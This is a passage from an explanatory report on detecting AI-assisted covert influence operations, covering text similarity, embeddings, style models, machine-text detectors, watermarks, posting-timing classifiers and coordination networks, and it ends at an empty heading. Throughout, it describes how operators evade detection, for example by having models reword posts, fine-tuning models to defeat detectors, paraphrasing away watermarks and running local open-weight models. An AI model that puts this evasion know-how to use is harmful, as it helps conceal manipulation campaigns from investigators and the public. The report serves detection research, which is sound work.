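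The published cases are also a selected group. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, and nobody knows how many it missed. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Careless operators are probably overrepresented, since an operation whose staff paste their work reports into ChatGPT is much easier to expose than one whose staff ask only for translations. A list of confirmed operations isn't enough to calculate precision, because that also requires the number of ordinary users whom the same checks flagged.

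Selection also affects what readers can infer about reach from the cases. Anthropic disrupted several operations before they could build an audience, so their low ratings may reflect early bans more than any weakness in AI-written propaganda.

A single company may not have all the records of an operation. The "No Bell" user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes Russian operators who made videos with other companies' tools. Anthropic found users who reached Claude through third-party services that hid their internet addresses. A provider may then have the text of every request but lack good evidence of where the operator is.

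Open-weight models leave a bigger gap because anyone can download and run them, so the only logs may be on the operator's own computers. The Chinese reports describe such a system, and the campaign against Takaichi shows that a refusal by ChatGPT may not stop an operation. For now, some operators with access to local models still use commercial ones. The two Chinese campaigns about American technology used an American model, and OpenAI could not determine why. If operators like these moved all their writing and office work to models on their own machines, investigators would have to start from the public posts.

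## Text signals when every post is different

Comparing the text of public posts is the obvious way to start, since anyone can read them. Some methods find only identical posts, while others can match posts that express the same meaning in entirely different words.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, compared several of these methods on campaigns they had created themselves, so they knew which channels belonged to each one. They started with posts from 195 real Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. Without posting anything on Telegram, they added to this data groups of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels, whose posts were written by a language model. Each invented channel had ten ordinary news posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts that pushed a fictional claim, such as one about a made-up relief group diverting aid convoys.

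The researchers measured success with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen campaign channel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

### Copies and near-copies

To find exact copies, a program removes trivial differences such as capitalization and looks for posts whose remaining text is identical. In the Telegram test, this method found copy-and-paste campaigns perfectly. When the model reworded the claim for each channel, the AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.53, which is no better than guessing.

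Near-copy methods allow for some editing. A program divides each post into shingles, which are short overlapping runs of words, and calculates what share of the shingles in either post appear in both. Suppose that three accounts in one operation complain about a data centre, and so does a resident who has nothing to do with them:

- **A:** "The new data centre will double our electricity bills."
- **B:** "Our electricity bills will double because of the new data centre."
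- **C:** "Why should families pay twice as much for power so a tech firm can run its servers?"
- **Resident:** "My power bill doubled after the data centre opened."

The table compares the other posts with A. The first two columns are exact calculations, but the meaning similarities are invented for illustration.

| Compared with A | Shared words | Shared two-word shingles | Meaning similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
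| B | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Resident | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.78 |

A and B share nine of the eleven words that appear in either, so their word overlap is 9/11, or 0.82. C shares no words with A, although the same operation wrote both.

Comparing every pair of posts would take too long on a large platform, so programs often use a shortcut called MinHash. A formula gives each shingle a number that looks random, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each post. The chance that two posts have the same smallest number equals their shingle overlap. With 100 formulas, A and B would match on about 50, and A and C on none.

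The near-copy method in the Telegram test compared words and word pairs and gave more weight to rare ones. It still worked fairly well on reworded claims that named an invented organisation, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, probably because the model had to keep the name. For vague claims without a distinctive name, the AUC was 0.74 to 0.80, and it was only 0.63 for a campaign of five channels.

### Similarity of meaning

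An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Developers train an embedding model so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, even if their words differ. To compare two lists, a and b, a program usually calculates their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the denominator corrects for the vectors' magnitudes. Two texts with the same embedding score 1, and unrelated texts score near 0.

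Antonakaki and Ioannidis counted two posts as matching if they had a similarity score of at least 0.85 and appeared within six hours of each other. Their embedding model covered both English and Russian, so it could also match a post with its translation. The method had an AUC of 1.00 for every campaign with four posts a day per channel, including those with half their channels in Russian, so rewording by a language model did not hide campaigns that posted this often.

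Quieter campaigns were much harder to find. When each channel made a vague claim in its own voice once a day, the AUC was still 0.87, but an analyst reviewing the ten highest-scoring channels would usually have found none from the campaign. The real channels at the top of the list resembled one another more than the campaign's channels did.

An investigator could lower the threshold, but this also catches sincere people, because the method measures what people say, and those who hold a view say much the same thing as those who pretend to. In the data centre example, a threshold of 0.85 links A only to B. To link A to C, the investigator would have to lower it to 0.72, which also links A to the resident. No threshold can include C and leave out the resident, because the resident's post is closer to A than C is.

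The same thing happened with real channels in the Telegram test. To find 80 percent of the quiet campaign's channels, the researchers had to accept false alarms on 16.6 percent of the real ones, which would be about 30 real channels for every eight from the campaign. The method wrongly flagged 30 percent of "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27 percent of those aligned with Iran, but 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups are very small, but channels that all repeat the same news sources are clearly more likely to be wrongly flagged. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, similarly warn that many people may post about the same topic after an event without any plan to do so.

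Embeddings may also become less useful as more ordinary people write with AI. In another part of the Telegram test, a language model also wrote the genuine channels' posts. These channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones, and the AUC for detecting a reworded campaign fell to about 0.6. The drop would probably be smaller on a real platform, where people use different models and do not all react to the same few news sources.

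### Four measures in one score

Five months earlier, the same two researchers had combined several signals into one score in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, May 2026). The paper covers 353,223 posts and comments from six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities, drawn from six overlapping periods of political news between October 2023 and May 2026. Four of these periods have no Reddit data because Reddit's search returned nothing for them.

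The researchers calculated four measures for each channel or community:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Lexical diversity (D) | The number of different words in a 500-word stretch divided by 500, averaged over all such stretches |
| Burstiness (B) | (σ − μ) / (σ + μ), where μ is the average gap between posts and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps |
| Rhetorical repetition (R) | Overlap between its 100 most common three-word phrases and those of each other source, averaged |
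| Semantic homogenisation (H) | Average cosine similarity between pairs of its posts, from a sample of up to 800 |

They rescaled each measure so that the lowest source in a period got 0 and the highest got 1, then combined them with equal weights:

score = 0.25H + 0.25B + 0.25R − 0.25D

Diversity counts against the score because the researchers expected templated or AI-assisted writing to have a narrower vocabulary.

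IntelSlava, a pro-Russian news aggregator, ranked first in four of the six periods by the paper's count, with scores of 0.45 to 0.60. But in one of those four, the paper lists a higher score for wartranslated, a channel that translates reports from the war in Ukraine. Rybar ranked last among the Telegram channels in every period, although its posts were the most similar in meaning in most periods.

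Rybar's score is low mainly because it writes in Russian. Russian words take many different endings, so its vocabulary looks more diverse than that of an English channel. Its three-word phrases also cannot match English ones. The researchers excluded Rybar from their separate comparison of lexical diversity for this reason but included it in the combined score.

The study had no reliable list of which sources were really coordinated, so Antonakaki and Ioannidis reported no precision or error rates. They judged the score partly by whether the rankings stayed similar from one period to the next, but lasting habits, such as writing about one war in one language, would also keep rankings stable. In the two largest periods, posts by members of r/CredibleDefense, a Reddit community about military affairs, were more similar than those of any Telegram channel because the members used the same specialist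 vocabulary.

The formula is also a weak measure of coordination. Only one of its four measures, rhetorical repetition, compares sources with each other. Because the measures are rescaled, some source always gets the top value on each one, even if no sources are coordinated. OpenAI found in its logs that a user connected to Rybar was generating comments for seemingly unrelated accounts. The score could not have been used to detect this because it did not cover those accounts.

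### Writing style

People often punctuate, spell and phrase things the same way when they write about different subjects. Like an embedding model, a style model turns a text into a list of numbers, but its developers train it to give similar lists to texts by the same author, whatever the texts are about.

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, tested whether style could identify AI-written Reddit comments even after attempts to disguise them. They gave the style method 100 samples of a model's ordinary writing for comparison. Its AUC averaged 0.95 across the disguises, which included rewording by another model, while two widely used detectors averaged 0.66 and 0.70. The samples gave the style method an advantage, but a method that compared comments with the same samples by meaning instead of style averaged only 0.73.

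Detection based on style can still fail on a single post. When the researchers trained a model to imitate particular people, the detector could not tell its texts from human ones if it was given only one at a time. It could tell them apart when given many texts together, so an account's whole history is better evidence than any one post.

A shared writing style can help show that one person writes for two accounts. It is weaker evidence that fifty accounts are connected when a language model writes their posts, because the style may be the model's, and posts by sincere people who use that model would share it.

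### Machine-text detectors

A machine-text detector estimates whether AI wrote a text, without comparing it with other posts. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model. DetectGPT, an early example from 2023, made small changes to a passage and measured how much less probable the changed versions were. The drop tended to be larger for AI-written text than for human writing, because a model usually produces wording to which it assigns high probability. Other detectors are classifiers trained on human and AI writing.

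Short posts contain little text for either kind of detector to analyze. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, generated 505,159 tweets on eleven controversial topics such as Brexit and abortion. They compared ordinary models with fine-tuned ones, trained further on real tweets. The table gives the detectors' accuracy on tweets from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Humans wrote half of the tweets in each test, so guessing would score 50 percent.

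| Who or what judged the tweets | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on that same model's tweets | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars, a free detector, with its standard settings | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

An investigator would rarely have the thousands of labelled posts from an operation's private model needed to train the classifier in the first row. GPTZero's results are a better indication of what an investigator could expect. It did well on tweets from ordinary AI models but no better than guessing on tweets from fine-tuned models.

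Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, got better results by training detectors on more realistic examples. They had models imitate individual Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages and reply where those users had replied. The AI-written posts averaged 136 characters. The best existing detector had an AUC of 0.70, while the researchers' best detector reached 0.97. Its AUC fell to 0.92 on posts of under 50 characters and to 0.73 on posts in Chinese.

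The AUC dropped to 0.72 on posts by real Twitter bots that the detectors had not seen in training. *MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) contains 472,097 posts in 22 languages, made up of human posts and AI versions of them. A detector trained on this collection had an AUC of 0.97 on posts from it but only 0.58 on the real bots.

Judging whole accounts worked far better. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of all an account's posts, their best AUC on the real bots rose to 0.99, and 20 posts per account were enough to reach 0.97. But these bots were easy to detect. One of the researchers, Filippo Menczer, had collected them with a colleague for an earlier study by looking for accounts whose own posts revealed that they used AI.

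False alarms are a serious problem, especially for people who write in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test of seven detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly labelled more than half of these essays as AI-written but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Learners tend to use common, predictable words, which detectors can mistake for a sign of AI writing. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices sound more like a native speaker's, the false alarms fell sharply.

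Some newer detectors still mistake writing by non-native English speakers for AI text. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test in which 16 systems flagged English learners' essays more often than other essays. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on academic texts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT existed, and found false alarm rates from 0 to 100 percent. Professional human editing raised one detector's rate from 25 to 32 percent and lowered another's from 17 to 8 percent. The data came from an editing company that employs one of the researchers.

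Binoculars had almost no false alarms on those academic texts, but it was barely better than guessing on GPT-4o's tweets. A low false alarm rate is not much use if a detector misses most AI writing.

These studies used essays and papers, but the gap between native and non-native writers could be wider for social media posts. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin found a significant gap only in texts of under 300 words, and nearly all posts are shorter than that. An immigrant's English posts about their home country's politics may therefore look both foreign and AI-generated to an investigator.

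### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI company adds as its model writes. In one common design, a secret key splits the model's vocabulary into favoured words and others before each new word, and the model picks favoured words more often than it otherwise would. Someone with the key counts the favoured words and calculates how far the total is above what chance would produce:

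z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here g is the number of favoured words, T is the total number of words, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that the key favours. Suppose γ is 0.25 and half of the words in a watermarked text are favoured. In a 300-word text, z is 10, which would practically never happen by chance. In a 30-word post, z is only about 3.2, and nearly 2,800 in every million unmarked posts would have at least that many favoured words by chance.

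Researchers often test watermarks on texts much longer than most posts. The shortest texts tested in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) are 300 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

When another model rewords a text, it replaces many of the favoured words. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), researchers detected Google's SynthID watermark in only 59 of the marked texts (20 percent), and rewording removed it from 58 of those. They used an open-source version, so Google's own system may do better. They also cite a test in which SynthID was still detectable in about 50 percent of texts after rewording and 23 percent after translation.

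European Union law is making watermarks more common. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) explains that AI companies must mark generated text, images, audio and video in machine-readable form, and that systems on sale before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Anthropic now marks Claude's output worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*), and OpenAI plans to mark text and code generated in the EU (Bonk, 2026, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*).

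Byrne (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, that the public still had no effective tools to check for a watermark. Operators can also avoid watermarks by running, on their own computers, an open-weight model that doesn't add them.

### Sincere people who write with AI

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show that an account belongs to an operation, because ordinary users also write with AI. Dawkins and colleagues point out that AI can help people write clearly in a language they do not know well. Others use it to fix their spelling or shorten a long complaint.

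The value of the signal depends on how many genuine users write with AI. On the earlier hypothetical platform, 320 of 1,000,000 accounts belong to an operation. If 90 percent of the operation's accounts use AI and only 1 percent of genuine ones do, the likelihood ratio is 90. If 30 percent of genuine accounts use AI, the ratio falls to 3, and a perfect detector of AI text would flag 288 of the operation's accounts and about 300,000 genuine ones.

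It would also miss operations such as "Dark Clark", whose operators mostly used ChatGPT for internal reports.

### What the content may still give away

Careless operators sometimes post a model's reply without reading it, even when it contains a refusal or part of their instructions. Such leftovers are strong evidence that an account uses AI, but they are rare. Trokhymovych and colleagues found traces of the prompt in only about 0.2 percent of the posts they generated. In the Telegram test, 3 to 6 percent of the campaign posts that the model should have rewritten in each channel's voice were also still exact copies. The exact-copy method did not find those campaigns, but an analyst who already suspected a few of the channels could search them for copied posts.

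Translation errors can reveal the language a text was translated from. The International Burke Institute's website, for example, used the phrase "Svetofor coalition", which leaves the Russian word for "traffic light" untranslated. Sharing a rare error like this is stronger evidence that two texts are linked than sharing mistakes common among Russian speakers.

Images can connect accounts whose text has nothing in common. A program can reduce each picture to a short code that barely changes when the picture is resized or compressed, then search for close matches on other accounts. This finds reused profile photographs and memes, but popular memes are weak evidence of a connection, and an operator can now generate a new picture for every post.

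Operators may also give a model a list of points to make. An investigator can look for such a list by recording the specific claims in each post, regardless of wording, and checking which accounts keep making the same combination. Common claims such as "electricity is too expensive" are almost useless here. Coincidence is a much less likely explanation when five accounts all cite the same invented statistic, misname the same official and mention the same obscure town. They could still have got all three from a public source, such as a campaign group's newsletter, so the investigator needs to look for one before concluding that someone secretly gave them a list.

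## The timing and order of an account's actions

An account's public history, with the text removed, is a list of actions and times. For example, an account might start a thread at 14:02, comment on another at 14:03, then do nothing for three days. A language model can reword every post without changing this list, so the list may still be useful when text comparison fails.

The most detailed test of this idea is *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026), which studied more than 38 million actions by 12,064 Reddit users from 2015 to 2018. Ninety-nine of the users were IRA accounts. In April 2018 Reddit had named 944 accounts with suspected links to the agency, but 797 had no visible activity when the researchers collected their data, and another 48 had too little to analyse.

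### Afternoon in St Petersburg, morning in New York

The IRA's Reddit accounts were busiest between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC, which is early morning in the United States and mid-afternoon in St Petersburg. Schneider and colleagues thought this timing was strategic, because posts made then could shape the day's discussions in the United States. But office staff in St Petersburg would be at their desks then anyway.

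Boyd, Spangher and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing the Internet Research Agency’s Social Media Operations*, favoured office hours as the explanation for the timing. They found that the IRA launched the overwhelming majority of its Facebook ads between 9:00 and 18:00 Moscow time. Most of its Twitter activity fell within the same hours, although some accounts were active at every hour of the day. Both ads and tweets peaked at 17:00. The researchers concluded that the IRA had made no serious attempt to hide where it was working.

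| | UTC | New York (summer) | St Petersburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office day begins | 06:00 | 02:00 | 09:00 |
| Reddit peak begins | 12:00 | 08:00 | 15:00 |
| Reddit peak ends, ads and tweets peak | 14:00 | 10:00 | 17:00 |
| Office day ends | 15:00 | 11:00 | 18:00 |

Both explanations are probably partly right. Office hours explain why the IRA launched so few ads after 18:00, when it was still late morning in New York. The American audience could explain why activity peaked so late in the Russian working day.

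Managers thought about the audience. *#TrollTracker*, by the disinformation researchers at DFRLab, describes a 2018 criminal complaint that quotes advice to staff that "LGBT groups are often active at night". The U.S. Department of Justice described a night shift, which may account for some of the tweets outside office hours.

Clock changes could help distinguish between the two explanations. Americans move their clocks in March and November, but Russia has kept the same time all year since late 2014. When US clocks change, the peak should move by an hour in UTC if the staff followed their American readers, but stay where it is if they followed the office day. Neither team reported this comparison.

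Even a clear pattern of office hours identifies only a time zone, not a country, since Nairobi and Riyadh have the same time as Moscow. *Disinformation Warfare* (2018) rightly concluded only that the hours of the IRA's tweets did not rule out posting from Russia. Weekend activity is little help either. *Who Let The Trolls Out?* (2018) found that the IRA's Reddit accounts were less active on weekends, but so were the ordinary Reddit users Schneider's team studied.

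A sudden drop in posting is also easy to misread. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. Widely shared posts on X then claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet in communities around Germany's AfD party and Donald Trump's supporters. According to *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* by Graphika, which analyses online networks, the most cited chart showed automated traffic from Yandex's network. Most of that traffic comes from the program that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, so the chart contained no information about social media accounts. Graphika counted 40,365 posts in AfD-related communities on 11 October, 4 percent fewer than on the previous Sunday. Over the preceding 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 percent.

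### Bursts and long silences

The IRA's Reddit accounts alternated between bursts of activity and long silences. Schneider and colleagues found that 25.2 percent of the accounts' actions were followed by another within a minute, compared with 12.8 percent for ordinary users. Gaps of more than 72 hours were also more common, at 4.4 percent compared with 1.3 percent.

Quick second actions and long silences are weak signals for judging a single account. An IRA account is only about twice as likely as an ordinary one to follow one action quickly with another, and about 3.4 times as likely to go silent for a long time. An investigator can't multiply the ratio for every quick action, because one batch of posts produces many short gaps that share a cause and so aren't independent evidence.

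Bursts also have several possible causes. IRA staff may have been filling quotas, as Howard and colleagues thought, or rushing to tweet about local news, as Spangher and colleagues suggested. Automated posting tools probably contributed too, since *Russian trolls speaking Russian* (2020) found that the agency's Russian-language tweets arrived at periodic intervals that changed over time. An ordinary person who shares one link in four Reddit communities also produces a burst.

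### Turning a history into a policy

Schneider's team used only the order of events in their classifier, leaving out clock times and the length of gaps between events. They described each sequence with states and actions. A state is the account's current situation, such as having just started a thread, commented in a discussion it had already joined, or received a reply. An action is what the account does next. The model has twelve states. Its six actions are starting a thread, commenting directly on a thread's original post, waiting for a reply, and replying to someone else's comment in agreement, in disagreement or neutrally.

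An account's policy is the probability of each action in each state. Suppose an account starts ten threads. After eight of them, the user's next action is to start another thread, and after the other two, the user waits for a reply. The policy for the state "just started a thread" is then 0.8 for a new thread, 0.2 for waiting and 0 for everything else. Doing the same for all twelve states gives a table of 72 numbers that describes the account.

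The researchers estimated these numbers in three ways:

- **Counting** divides the number of times the user took each action in a state by the number of times the account was in that state, as in the example. It works poorly for states that the account rarely or never reached.
- **Inverse reinforcement learning** works backwards from behaviour to a possible goal. If a user keeps starting threads, the program looks for a set of rewards that would make this a sensible choice. It then calculates what someone seeking those rewards would do in every state.
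- **Generative adversarial imitation learning**, or GAIL, uses two competing programs. One imitates the user's choices, while the other tries to tell the imitations from the real ones. Training continues until the second program can no longer do so, and the imitator's policy then serves as the estimate for the account.

The method depends partly on what the comments say. To label a reply as agreement or disagreement, the team used a language model that read the reply and the comment it answered.

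### Results from three actions to a full history

In each of 25 runs, the researchers compared the 99 IRA accounts with 99 ordinary accounts that had histories of similar length. They trained a classifier on two-thirds of the accounts and tested it on the rest, rotating the thirds so that it classified every account once.

They reported the macro-F1. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of a group's members that the classifier finds:

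F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for IRA accounts and ordinary accounts. Because the two groups were the same size, a score of 95 percent means the classifier classified about 95 of every 100 accounts correctly. For comparison, the team trained a classifier on embeddings of each account's posts. The table shows median scores.

| Actions available | Counting | Inverse reinforcement learning | GAIL | Text embeddings |
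|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 91.4% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.2% |
| First 50 | 94.4% | 92.9% | 94.4% | 89.7% |
| Full history | 93.9% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 91.2% |

Using the timing and order of actions to detect IRA accounts has a large advantage over using text after three actions, and a modest one with a full history. Three posts contain few words, but IRA accounts already differed from ordinary users in their choice of actions. They often began by starting several new threads in quick succession, whereas ordinary users more often began by replying in existing discussions. However, a newcomer who joins Reddit to share three articles from her own blog would look much like an IRA account.

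The more elaborate ways of estimating a policy added little. The team also tested BLOC, a simpler method that writes an account's actions and pauses as a string of letters, then counts short combinations of those letters. With ten actions, BLOC averaged 89.8 percent, while the three policy methods averaged between 89.5 and 90.2 percent. BLOC matched them without using labels for agreement, which suggests that reading the replies was unnecessary.

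These scores come from a test in which half of the accounts belonged to the IRA, a far higher share than on any real platform. With ten actions, the GAIL classifier wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of ordinary accounts. If the same rate applied to all 11,965 ordinary users in the study, the classifier would wrongly flag about 1,020 of them, alongside 88 correctly flagged IRA accounts.

The choice of ordinary users may also have made the classifier's task easier. The researchers drew them from 15 communities about news, politics, human rights and sexual identity, and deliberately included the most active members. The IRA accounts often posted elsewhere, including in communities for cryptocurrency and funny pictures. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to distinguish people who share links from people who argue about politics. A fairer test would include ordinary users who mostly share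 links.

### Three kinds of IRA account

Schneider and colleagues grouped the 99 IRA accounts by their policies. In a group of 50, the median account devoted 84.6 percent of its actions to starting threads. In another group of 31, comments on original posts made up 72.5 percent. Accounts in both groups rarely replied to anyone else's comment.

The remaining 18 accounts looked more like ordinary ones. Waiting for a reply made up 29.3 percent of their actions, close to the 25.3 percent for ordinary users. But starting threads made up 34.4 percent of their actions, compared with 4.9 percent for ordinary users.

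The classifier consistently labeled three accounts on Reddit's IRA list as ordinary. The researchers read the accounts' posts and found no clear sign of state sponsorship. Reddit may have listed them by mistake, or it may have had evidence that outsiders lacked, such as internet addresses. The researchers also suggested that IRA staff might have used them as personal or cover accounts. If Reddit listed them by mistake, the classifier was right and its score is slightly too low.

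### Random noise and deliberate disguise

The team tested the methods on bad data by replacing some of each account's actions with random ones. The counting method's score fell from 94.4 to 93.4 percent with 10 percent of actions replaced, and to 90.9 percent with 40 percent replaced. All three methods stayed above 80 percent until half of the actions were random.

This is good evidence that the method can tolerate missing or garbled records. It is much weaker evidence that the method can catch operators who want to avoid detection, because they would try to copy ordinary users rather than choose actions at random.

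In a second test, closer to this situation, the researchers simulated accounts that began with an ordinary user's behaviour and later switched to an IRA account's. The policy classifier did slightly better than one based on text when the switch came early, but not when the account had a longer ordinary history. Even in this test, the simulated operator did not try to adapt after the switch.

An account's behaviour can also change for reasons other than a takeover. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) used BLOC to measure how much Twitter accounts' behaviour changed from one session to the next (*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*). Genuine users usually changed a moderate amount, while automated accounts often changed very little or a great deal. The IRA's @TEN_GOP switched suddenly between ordinary-looking and repetitive activity.

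The classifier had an average F1 of 0.88 across 32 state campaigns, with scores ranging from 0.71 to 1.00. It was always trained on labelled accounts from the same campaign as the accounts it was classifying. The results therefore show how well behaviour can be used to find more of a campaign's accounts when some are already known. An operation with no known accounts would probably be harder to find.

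### AI agents on a schedule

The Reddit study's labels came from a single agency whose staff ran accounts by hand, probably with some help from posting tools. Operators can now use AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as reading a feed and posting a comment. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a detector that relies on the assumption that accounts run by language models behave more regularly than people do, but data from real agents suggest that this is often untrue.

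Much of this data comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, a program that wakes them at set intervals to work through a checklist. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate agents that followed this schedule from agents that people were prompting. Li used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. It is 0 for an account that posts exactly every four hours. Li took a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent scored below 0.5 and 54.8 percent scored above 1.

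In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) interpreted irregular timing in the opposite way. They examined posts and comments by the 100 busiest agents still active at the end of their study. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, with a coefficient above 0.7, but more than a quarter of the gaps were under a second. The researchers concluded that software was acting in rapid batches.

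Irregular timing is poor evidence that a person runs an account, although regular timing is fairly good evidence of a schedule. Suppose the gaps between an account's actions are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1,436 minutes. The average is 288 minutes and the standard deviation is about 574, so the coefficient of variation is about 2. These gaps could come from a script that runs once a day or from a person who posts during a coffee break.

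Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed new login details. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7 percent of those that posted in the first six hours afterward, and Li argues that people had reconnected them quickly. But Li also attributes a rise in regular posting over the following days to scheduled agents resuming before human operators did. These explanations conflict, so the shutdown is weak support for the method.

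AI agents' timing also varies by product. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared how six AI agents sent requests to websites. Claude was fast and consistent, Gemini was slow but evenly paced, and ChatGPT had the most variable gaps between requests. A website's owner might use these differences to guess which product a visitor is using, but this would not reveal an influence operation, since many honest people use the same products.

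Moltbook's agents, like the IRA's Reddit accounts, seldom commented in threads they had started. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents did so in only 8.6 percent of their threads that drew any comments. They cite research in which Reddit users took part in roughly 30 to 40 percent of the threads they had started. A classifier trained on the IRA's accounts might therefore flag agents like these. But the researchers traced much of the agents' behaviour to Moltbook's instruction files, and it changed when the files did. The agents also had no reason to pass as human, so covert agents could behave very differently.

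There is some evidence that accounts using AI can have ordinary patterns of action. Ariyarathne's team studied 1,140 accounts in a network that used ChatGPT to write posts, including cryptocurrency scams. The accounts' actions changed over time about as much as those of genuine users. They differed more clearly from genuine users in the kinds of content they posted, such as links, images and hashtags.

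The scarcity of replies may be the easiest part of the IRA's pattern for an AI-enabled operation to avoid. Most of the agency's Reddit accounts rarely replied to anyone, possibly because holding a conversation in a second language takes more work than posting a link. A language model reduces that work, and OpenAI has already found operators generating replies in bulk.

Scheduling software can hide an operator's working hours from people who see only the posts, but it doesn't change when the operator logs in to an AI company's service. For example, the ChatGPT users who claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy were active during mainland Chinese business hours.

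## Coordination between accounts and across platforms

An operator can give every account its own voice and an ordinary-looking routine, but accounts in the same operation still have to act together, for example by sending readers to the same website, reposting one another or repeating the same claim. Investigators look for these overlaps by building a coordination network, a graph that links accounts whose actions are more alike than chance would explain.

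Comparing accounts can expose behaviour that looks innocent in a single account. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) note that one Twitter user changing their handle is not unusual, but a group of accounts trading handles in rotation is unlikely to be a coincidence. They linked accounts that had used the same handle. One of the clusters they found had six accounts that shared seven handles, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and seemed to be trying to raise money from both sides.

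### A network from three accounts and four links

Pacheco and colleagues start with a guess about what an operation is doing, because that determines which records to compare. If they suspect that some accounts are promoting a website, they compare links. They list which accounts shared which links, give rare links more weight, calculate how similar each pair of accounts is, drop the weak connections and examine the groups of accounts that remain connected.

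Suppose 1,000 accounts on a platform shared links last month. Three of them, A, B and C, each shared three of these four links once:

| Link | Accounts that shared it | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-page newspaper story | 500 | 0.69 | yes | yes | yes |
| Popular music video | 400 | 0.92 | yes | | yes |
| Storm warning | 250 | 1.39 | | yes | yes |
| Article on a little-known website | 10 | 4.61 | yes | yes | |

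Any two of these accounts have two links in common, so a plain count would treat all three pairs alike. But half of the accounts shared the newspaper story, which makes it poor evidence of a connection. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a formula from text search, corrects for this:

weight = times the account shared the link × ln(all accounts / accounts that shared the link)

The program then compares the accounts' lists of weights by cosine similarity, as text methods do with embeddings. For A and B, the products of matching weights add up to 0.69² + 4.61², or about 21.7. Dividing this by the product of the two lists' vector lengths, 4.75 and 4.86, gives a similarity of 0.94.

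| Pair | Links in common | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Newspaper story, little-known website | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| A and C | Newspaper story, music video | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| B and C | Newspaper story, storm warning | 0.67 | 0.27 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the program links only A and B. It repeats the calculation for every other pair of accounts, and each group of accounts connected by links is a cluster.

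Two accounts may share the same rare link because both subscribe to the same newsletter, so one such link is weak evidence of coordination. Investigators usually leave out accounts that have shared too little. When Pacheco and colleagues compared images in tweets about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, they excluded accounts with fewer than five images. They also recommend inspecting each cluster by hand, since the calculation finds accounts that act alike but doesn't show why.

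Very active accounts cause a different problem, because two busy news channels will have many similar posts just from covering the same events. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis first ranked channels by the raw number of matching posts in their Telegram test, large genuine channels ranked above the campaign's. They solved this by dividing the number of matches by √(n₁ × n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are each channel's number of posts. Two channels with 1,000 posts each and 50 matches then score 0.05, while two with 40 posts each and 20 matches score 0.5.

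### Thresholds and time windows

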